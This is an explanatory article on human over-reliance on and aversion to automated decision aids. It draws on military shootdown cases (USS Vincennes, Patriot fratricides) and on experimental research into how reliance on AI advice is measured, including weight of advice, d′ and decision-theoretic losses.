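# Over-trust in AI Output, Algorithm Aversion and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

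## What are algorithm aversion and over-trust, and when is each a mistake?

In many workplaces, a machine now produces a judgment, such as a diagnosis, risk score or warning, and a person decides whether to act on it. That person may accept wrong output, which is called over-reliance, or reject correct output, which is called under-reliance. Two attitudes contribute to these errors. Over-trust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment, or one's own, over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Psychologists and engineers have studied these problems in clinics, cockpits and military control rooms since the 1950s. Several laws on automated decisions now depend on a human reviewer who can avoid both errors.

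### Three shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing some 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to computers and operators' consoles, recorded the data those consoles received. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner climbed throughout, reaching 11,230 feet when it was 16 nautical miles from the ship and 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Yet in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. The crew had already labelled it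 an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military transponder code, probably from a plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and assigned it to the airliner.

The officer who advised the captain on air threats did not check the console directly in front of him, which displayed the rising altitude. He said of the men who reported the descent, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort incoming data to fit that belief.

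Later writers often describe the case as one in which people rejected a correct identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same claim to show how algorithm aversion can cause harm. The 1988 record contradicts this claim. Aegis was right about the aircraft's altitude, speed and civilian transponder code, but it could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed in his review that this remained a matter for human judgment.

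The reason the crew went against that data is still disputed. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history command, traces the error to a track number. In its account, Aegis had given the airliner a new number, but the captain asked about the old one, which by then belonged to a US Navy jet. The answer, "descending", was true of the jet. The 1988 investigators had ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft carry the same number at once, but their timeline gives Cox's account some support. In it, an operator briefly called up the old number when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, and the ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 380. On either account, nobody aboard compared the system's altitude with their own opinion and chose the opinion, so the crew under-relied on correct data without showing algorithm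 aversion.

American crews of the Patriot, an Army air-defence missile system, made the opposite error in Iraq in 2003. On 22 March, a battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at it. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the crew checked for a friendly transponder signal, got no response and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed. The supposed missile was a Royal Air Force Tornado, and both airmen died. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that several other failures had contributed, including that of the Tornado's transponder.

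Patriot crews later shot down a second allied aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the incident. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a track before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, and a missile launched. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war destroyed allied aircraft, and this rate of 18% led an Army general to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the failures.

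### Trust, reliance and the names of the errors

John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it doesn't. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of following the system's output whatever one thinks of it. The F-18 case shows how much the two can differ. Commanders had put the Patriot launchers on standby because they had already lost some of their trust in the system, yet it still fired on its own classification. On the Vincennes, officers listened to colleagues instead of Aegis, although investigators found no distrust of the system. Trust in Aegis also did some harm that day. Cox recounts that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged correctly from his own radar that the contact was an airliner, but said nothing because he assumed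 that the Vincennes had better information.

Crossing what the person does with whether the output is right gives four outcomes:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance (the Tornado) |
| **Person goes against it** | Under-reliance (the Vincennes) | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong and acting accordingly. A person can avoid under-reliance by accepting everything, or over-reliance by rejecting everything, without relying appropriately.

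Lee and See recommend calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do. Trust above that level is over-trust, and trust below it is distrust. They add that a single overall level of trust is too crude, since a system may be reliable at one function and poor at another, or reliable only under some conditions. For example, a Patriot crew could sensibly trust the system's automatic mode with incoming ballistic missiles but doubt how it labelled targets when friendly aircraft were nearby. That mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, while Patriot worked in lower and far more crowded air. Hawley argues that crews have to learn such distinctions from experience, but that the Army taught them to trust the system without question.

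An older scheme, from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), also covers the people who decide what to automate. *Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, for instance by failing to monitor it. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must run the system. Hawley names misuse by Patriot crews as a major contributor to the shootdowns, but much of Hawley's evidence fits abuse at least as well. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army adopted the automatic mode, cut operators' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced crews. In its review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, described the operating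 protocol as "largely automatic" (quoted in MIT Technology Review).

Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which a person uses an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 brief, give the example of the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not step in. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong output despite evidence against it. The brief cites the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on the system accepted that hundreds of them were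 thieves, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault. The brief also counts the Patriot shootdowns as commission errors, but the term fits the Tornado case only loosely, because the one further check the crew are known to have made, the transponder query, seemed to confirm the symbol.

For decades the main worry about machine judgment was that people trusted it too little. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with simple statistical rules, which might only add up a few weighted facts about a person. The forecasts covered questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would succeed. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Clinicians still preferred their own judgment, and later comparisons, most of which pointed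 the same way, did little to change their practice. The phrase "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Other researchers have since found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person.

### When following the machine is a mistake

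A person can accept wrong advice without over-trusting the adviser. Suppose an adviser gets 90 of every 100 cases right, a person working alone gets 70 right, and nothing in a case indicates which of the two to believe. Always following the adviser produces 10 errors per 100 cases, compared with 30 for a person who always relies on their own judgment. Each of those 10 errors is an instance of over-reliance, even though the person followed the best policy available. Similarly, someone who sensibly overrules a poor adviser will sometimes reject correct advice, which counts as under-reliance.

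A person who can check the adviser's output may be able to spot three or four of its ten errors, even if they are less accurate than the adviser on average. By overriding it only in those cases, they would do better than either could alone. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for how well a reviewer tells right output from wrong, regardless of how readily they accept output in general.

How much to trust an adviser also depends on how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's count of nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat in Iraq. Suppose a hypothetical system recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. About 99.99% of its classifications would be right,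 but it would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator who knew only the 99.99% figure would trust a warning far too much.

The harm each error could cause also matters. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare the two mistakes a Patriot crew can make: failing to launch could cause thousands of deaths, while launching at a friendly aircraft could cause fewer than ten. When the harms are that unequal, the acceptance threshold, the amount of evidence a reviewer demands before accepting output, should be low, and it can be right to fire on a doubtful label. This argument applies to ballistic missiles, which can strike a city or a barracks. But the supposed missile that turned out to be a Tornado appeared to threaten the battery itself, so the case for firing on thin evidence was weaker.

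By this standard, the over-trust lay mainly in the Army's policy, and the soldiers who shot down the Tornado are hard to fault as individuals. They saw a hostile symbol, got no reply to their query and had very little time. The Army that trained them had much more information. Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, there had been reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, and operational tests had produced similar incidents.

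The failure to check aboard the Vincennes looks clearer, because a glance at a console would have shown that the report of a descent was false. Investigators still judged that the captain had acted prudently given what his crew told him, and his superiors disagreed about how much the false report had mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it "may have been pivotal". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

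Too little reliance can do just as much harm, though the harm appears only if the threat arrives. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, but no more missiles came after the order.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves or can override an automated decision. The person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call being "in the loop". In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the system does not fire if the operator does nothing. Under supervisory or "on-the-loop" control, the system acts by itself and the person intervenes when something looks wrong. Patriot's automatic mode works this way. The missile launches unless the operator stops it, so a lapse of attention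 is enough to let the machine's error through. The general who commissioned the Army's study described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Approval is formally the stricter arrangement, but how strict it is in practice depends on whether the approver can judge the output. Kahn and colleagues note in the 2024 brief that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and complains that officials think the requirement for human control is met by "a warm body at the system's control station".

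The remaining form of oversight is review after the event, through audits, appeals or boards of inquiry. Reviewers have time and records that operators lack. The analysts who read the Vincennes's tapes, for example, could follow the airliner's climb second by second. But reviewers cannot undo the decision, and they already know how it turned out. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley rejects that finding as hindsight bias. Review can still change what operators do next time. After 2003 the Army began to teach Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications, although incidents of the same kind were still occurring in tests of new software when Hawley wrote in 2017.

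## How are over-reliance and under-reliance measured?

Experimenters measure how far a machine changes people's minds by asking for their answer before the machine gives its own, then comparing it with their final answer. Accident investigators need the same comparison, but while they can usually work out what a crew did, they find it much harder to establish what the crew would have done without the machine.

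### The judge-adviser experiment

The usual design comes from research on how people take advice from one another. One person, the judge, receives advice from another, the adviser. Studies that use an AI as the adviser multiplied around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The judge answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and compares it with the judge's first answer, the advice and the judge's final answer.

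Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some written to deceive. For each review, they judged whether it was genuine, rated their confidence, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Every correct decision earned 12 cents. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

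When the answer is a number, experimenters often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If someone guesses that a house will sell for £300,000, an algorithm predicts £400,000, and the person settles on £325,000, they have moved £25,000 out of a possible £100,000, so the weight is 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If the advice equals the first guess, that distance is zero and the trial gives no score. The measure suits experiments on algorithm appreciation, in which people receive the same advice under different labels and the experimenter compares the weights. But it captures only influence, so the score here is 0.25 whether the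 house sells for £400,000 and the move was an improvement, or sells for £300,000 and the move was a mistake.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two measures of reliance for questions with a fixed set of answers. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

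An experimenter cannot tell from either count whether the reliance was right. In an invented example, Maya and Tom answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Working alone, each gets 70 right. They initially agree with the AI on 70 questions, 60 where everyone is right and 10 where everyone is wrong. They disagree with it on the other 30, and the AI is right on 20 of those. Maya switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. Tom switches in 18 of the 20 and in none of the 10.

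Maya and Tom both switch 18 times out of 30, a switch fraction of 60%, and both end up agreeing with the AI on 88 questions. But Maya finishes with 76 correct answers and Tom with 88.

### The eight combinations

To distinguish Maya from Tom, an experimenter has to record whether each answer was right. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes three ways to classify them. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues also use the first answer. The third is the "dominance" view from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023).

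| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
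| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If a person says "fake", the AI says "fake" and the person sticks with "fake", nobody can tell whether the AI had any effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts the same rule. The remaining four rows yield two scores:

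relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and received right advice

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and received wrong advice

A perfect judge scores 100% on both. Someone who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Maya's scores are 60% and 40%, and Tom's are 90% and 100%.

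Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together. Among Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw no highlighted words, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%). They were reluctant to switch, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference. The researchers instead took the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

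The dominance view concerns how the machine's influence changed the person's judgment. Cabitza and colleagues, who tried the approach on four medical case studies, divide that influence into a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, which they call algorithm appreciation, though that term usually means something else. The last column of the table also uses "over-reliance" in an unusual sense, to cover any case in which the AI changed the person's answer, even for the better. *Under what influence* (Cabitza, 2026), a later study of medical decisions, found that the AI's influence was greatest with X-rays, while with MRI scans people tended to stay anchored to their first answers. Agreement scores had not shown such differences.

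Each approach suits a different purpose. A psychologist studying whether advice changes minds has good reason to drop the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. But those cases matter to a hospital or an air force that employs a person to catch the machine's errors, because when Maya and the AI make the same mistake, the wrong output gets through whether or not the AI persuaded her.

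The choice of measure can also change the result greatly. Maya followed the AI's advice in 16 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, so the traditional measure gives an over-reliance rate of 80%. A measure limited to cases where she started with the right answer gives 60%, because she gave it up in 6 of 10. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides those six cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. Studies that report an "over-reliance rate" may be using different measures, so their rates may not be comparable.

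Raees and Papangelis found no agreed metric in the literature. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, excluding several that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Ten of the 22 took the traditional view, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight reported an under-reliance rate. The review's appendix prints the weight-of-advice fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped.

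The studies also tested a narrow range of people. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly online workers, and about half of all the studies list this kind of limitation. An online worker who has never tried to spot a fake hotel review has little knowledge to check the advice against, so the results may not apply well to a radiologist or an air-defence officer. Seven of the studies also used a simulated AI.

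### What a first answer changes

Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants to answer before seeing the advice, because the newer metrics need a first answer. Asking for one may change the behaviour being measured. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked through a case are mentally prepared for the advice and may react differently from people who see it immediately. People may also become anchored to their first answer, which the researchers suspect helps explain why their participants so rarely switched to correct advice. They cite an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, so designers also use the procedure as a remedy.

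In many workplaces, people see the machine's output before they make their own judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a hostile symbol on the screen without first being asked to classify the track themselves. If committing to an answer makes people hold on to it, laboratory studies that ask for an answer first will tend to understate over-reliance in such settings and overstate under-reliance.

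There are approximate ways around this problem. An experimenter can show the advice immediately and use the traditional measures, which do not require a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest collecting answers from people who work without advice and using those answers to predict what each participant would have said alone. This leaves the participant's task unchanged, but the prediction can be wrong for any particular person.

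### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than measuring their reliance on it, but the two were only very weakly related in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. At the end, participants rated four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", from 1 to 7. Those who reported more trust switched to right advice more often and kept their own right answers less often. Both relationships were statistically significant, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05, where zero would mean no relationship.

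*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger result with a questionnaire that asked more directly about people's reliance on the system. Scores correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the system's recommendations. That is a moderate correlation by the standards of psychology, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people.

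Trust questionnaires don't fully measure reliance, partly because reliance also depends on self-confidence and perceived risk. A questionnaire also produces one overall rating, while people decide case by case whether to rely on a system. Someone who trusts a system highly may still notice that a particular answer is absurd.

A questionnaire could not identify over-reliance even if it predicted reliance perfectly. In the hotel-review experiment, people with higher trust switched more often to the advice they were given, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their trust reflected a general readiness to accept advice, and they were not necessarily better or worse at judging which advice to accept.

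### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A person may follow a lot of wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as detecting a faint blip on a noisy radar screen.

When applied to advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right advice tends to make a stronger impression, but some wrong advice makes a stronger impression than some right advice. The reviewer accepts any advice whose impression exceeds an acceptance threshold. A reviewer who lowers the threshold accepts more right advice but also more wrong advice. To accept more right advice and less wrong advice, the reviewer needs better discrimination, which is the ability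 to tell the two apart.

The standard model represents the impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. The measure of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. A reviewer who follows the same share of right and wrong advice has a d′ of zero.

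Four invented reviewers each check an AI's answers to 200 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 160 right and 40 wrong. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The last column of the table adds 1 for each right answer rejected and 10 for each wrong answer accepted. The last two rows show the best possible results for a reviewer with a d′ of 0.8, first when the two errors are weighted equally and then when accepting a wrong answer is weighted ten times as heavily.

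| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct out of 200 | d′ | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 95% | 80% | 160 (80%) | 0.8 | 328 |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 30% | 124 (62%) | 0.8 | 184 |
| Reviewer C | 95% | 20% | 184 (92%) | 2.5 | 88 |
| Reviewer D | 60% | 60% | 112 (56%) | 0 | 304 |
| Best policy, equal costs | 98% | 91% | 161 (80.5%) | 0.8 | 366 |
| Best policy, ten to one | 23% | 6% | 74 (37%) | 0.8 | 148 |

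A and B are equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but B demands more evidence before accepting an answer. As a result, A accepts most of the AI's mistakes, while B rejects 40% of its correct answers. C accepts as much right advice as A but only a quarter as much wrong advice, which A could not have achieved by changing the threshold for acceptance. D cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and so often makes both errors, accepting 60% of the wrong answers and rejecting 40% of the right ones.

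The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what each error costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which proposes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, give the standard rule. They state it for a person who is hunting for errors. Turned round for a person who is accepting advice, it compares how typical an impression is of right advice with how typical it is of wrong advice. The reviewer should accept if that ratio is greater than:

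(share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is right) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, this comes to 40/160, or 0.25. The AI is right so often that the reviewer should accept an answer even when the impression it makes is up to four times as typical of wrong advice as of right advice. For someone with a d′ of 0.8, that means following about 98% of right advice and 91% of wrong advice. This gives 161 correct answers, compared with 160 for someone who accepts everything without looking. A also gets 160, because the eight mistakes A catches cancel out the eight correct answers A rejects. With that level of discrimination, A could have gained only one more correct answer, despite an over-reliance rate of 80%.

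If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the figure rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The same reviewer should now follow only about 23% of right advice and 6% of wrong advice. This policy does the least harm of any available to them, even though it gets only 37% of the cases correct. B, who was far behind A when the two errors were equally harmful, is now well ahead.

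A high over-reliance rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is irrational. Peh and colleagues instead define over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes. But their definition takes as given the reviewer's ability to tell correct output from incorrect output. A's employer might reasonably ask whether more time, training or information would have brought A's ability closer to C's.

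The rule also affects how to read experiments. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose eight reviews that it classified correctly and eight that it got wrong, so that every participant would see enough wrong advice. With equal costs, the best threshold is about 0.16 for a system that is right 86% of the time, but 1 for the advice that participants received. A participant who treated the AI as fairly reliable would therefore have scored badly in the experiment, even though doing so was sensible given the system's overall accuracy.

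Calculating d′ is also difficult when participants see few wrong recommendations. Someone who sees only four and rejects them all has followed 0% of the wrong advice, which makes d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of recommendations followed and 1 to the total, so zero out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%.

When researchers separate the two quantities in real data, discrimination is often weak. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.4. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right that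 often if they had always switched. They were actually right in about 52%.

Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also use too little of the advice. For comparison, they looked at how a second person who had not seen the AI's answer would have settled each dispute. These second judges sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.5, hardly any better than the first judges', yet the second judges settled about 62% of the disputes correctly. Most of their advantage came from siding with the AI more often, perhaps because they had no earlier answer to defend.

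An overall score can improve even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points but did not measurably improve this ability.

A d′ calculated over every case can mislead too, because it partly reflects what people already knew. Someone who never looks at the advice and is right 70% of the time will match 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1, which is higher than A's. Calculating d′ only from disagreements, as in the figures from Berger and colleagues, isolates the response to the advice. Maya's d′ falls from about 0.4 over all cases to zero over disagreements.

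### Measuring what each failure costs

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from a contradiction in the usual approach, which Maya's results illustrate. With the AI's help she gets 76 answers right, more than her 70 alone but fewer than the AI's 80. She seems to have under-relied on the AI, since she would have done better by accepting all its answers. But she accepted 16 wrong answers and rejected only 8 right ones, so by the traditional count her main fault was over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point out that published studies have had the same problem.

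They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Over-reliance then means a level above that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-reliance means a level below it. A single wrong acceptance no longer counts as over-reliance in itself. The method then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the AI or always following the person. For Maya this is 80.
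- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice in every case. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, this would be 90, because Maya and the AI are both wrong on the remaining 10.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did. Maya switched 18 times, and if all 18 had been cases where the AI was right, she would have scored 88.
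- The last is the person's actual score, 76.

The gap between baseline and benchmark, 10 points here, is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Maya's reliance loss is 2/10, or 0.2, and her discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2. Tom has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss. Both followed the AI in 60% of disagreements, slightly below the ideal of 67%, and each lost two correct answers as a result. Maya lost another twelve because she switched in the wrong cases, and telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would do little to recover them.

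Unlike d′, this method measures mistakes by the loss they cause. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, the loss is small however far the reliance level is from the ideal, because it hardly matters which one the person follows. The method also doesn't assume bell curves. But it needs a first answer, from the same person or another, and it treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover cases where someone settles on a number between their own estimate and the AI's.

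Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

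Another of the experiments, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a person and an AI together outperforming the AI alone.

These results depend on the benchmark, which is difficult to estimate. When almost every case is different, there is no record of how similar cases turned out. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues therefore let the ideal decision-maker treat the outcomes in the data as known, which no real person could do and which makes human discrimination look worse than it is. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together.

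Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis bears on the judge-adviser design. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but the reanalysis found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If that pattern holds more widely, asking for a first answer mainly changes how readily people accept advice and has little effect on how well they judge it. Laboratory estimates of discrimination would then carry over to ordinary work better than laboratory rates of over-reliance.

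## Are the two errors opposites, and which is more common?

Researchers often treat over-reliance and algorithm aversion as opposite ends of one scale. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on AI more than its reliability justifies, and they call algorithm aversion "the opposite". If so, a person prone to one error should not be prone to the other, and correcting one would tend to cause the other. The two best-known sets of experiments seem to put people at opposite ends of the scale, since people avoided algorithms in one and preferred them in the other.

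### Choosing a forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They forecast how well real past students had done compared with classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

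The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how the student had actually done. The second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, the third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned a dollar.

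People who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. This also happened when online participants forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and when people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. Human forecasts of students' success had 15–29% more error than the model's, and human forecasts of airline traffic had nearly twice as much. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts and their results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen how it performed, though in the smaller airline study that difference could have been due to chance.

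Confidence ratings suggest why. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, lowered people's confidence in human forecasts by less than half as much, and that drop could have been due to chance. People who had equal confidence in both usually bet on the human forecasts.

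In these studies, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than they chose the human. Participants turned against the model only after watching it make mistakes. Yet later papers often cite the studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

### Taking advice under different labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) kept the advice the same and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They were then all given the advice of 163 pounds and could revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took an average.

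People moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs and predicted how attractive someone would find a potential date. The team also asked other researchers to predict the dating result, and those researchers expected algorithm aversion.

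The two sets of results are compatible, given how the studies were designed. Logg's participants gave weight to an algorithm before learning how well it performed, much like the people in the earlier studies who had seen no forecasts and mostly bet on the model. Logg's participants could also keep part of their own estimate. Someone who moves 45% of the way toward an algorithm's figure has taken it seriously, but might still choose their own figure if they had to pick one.

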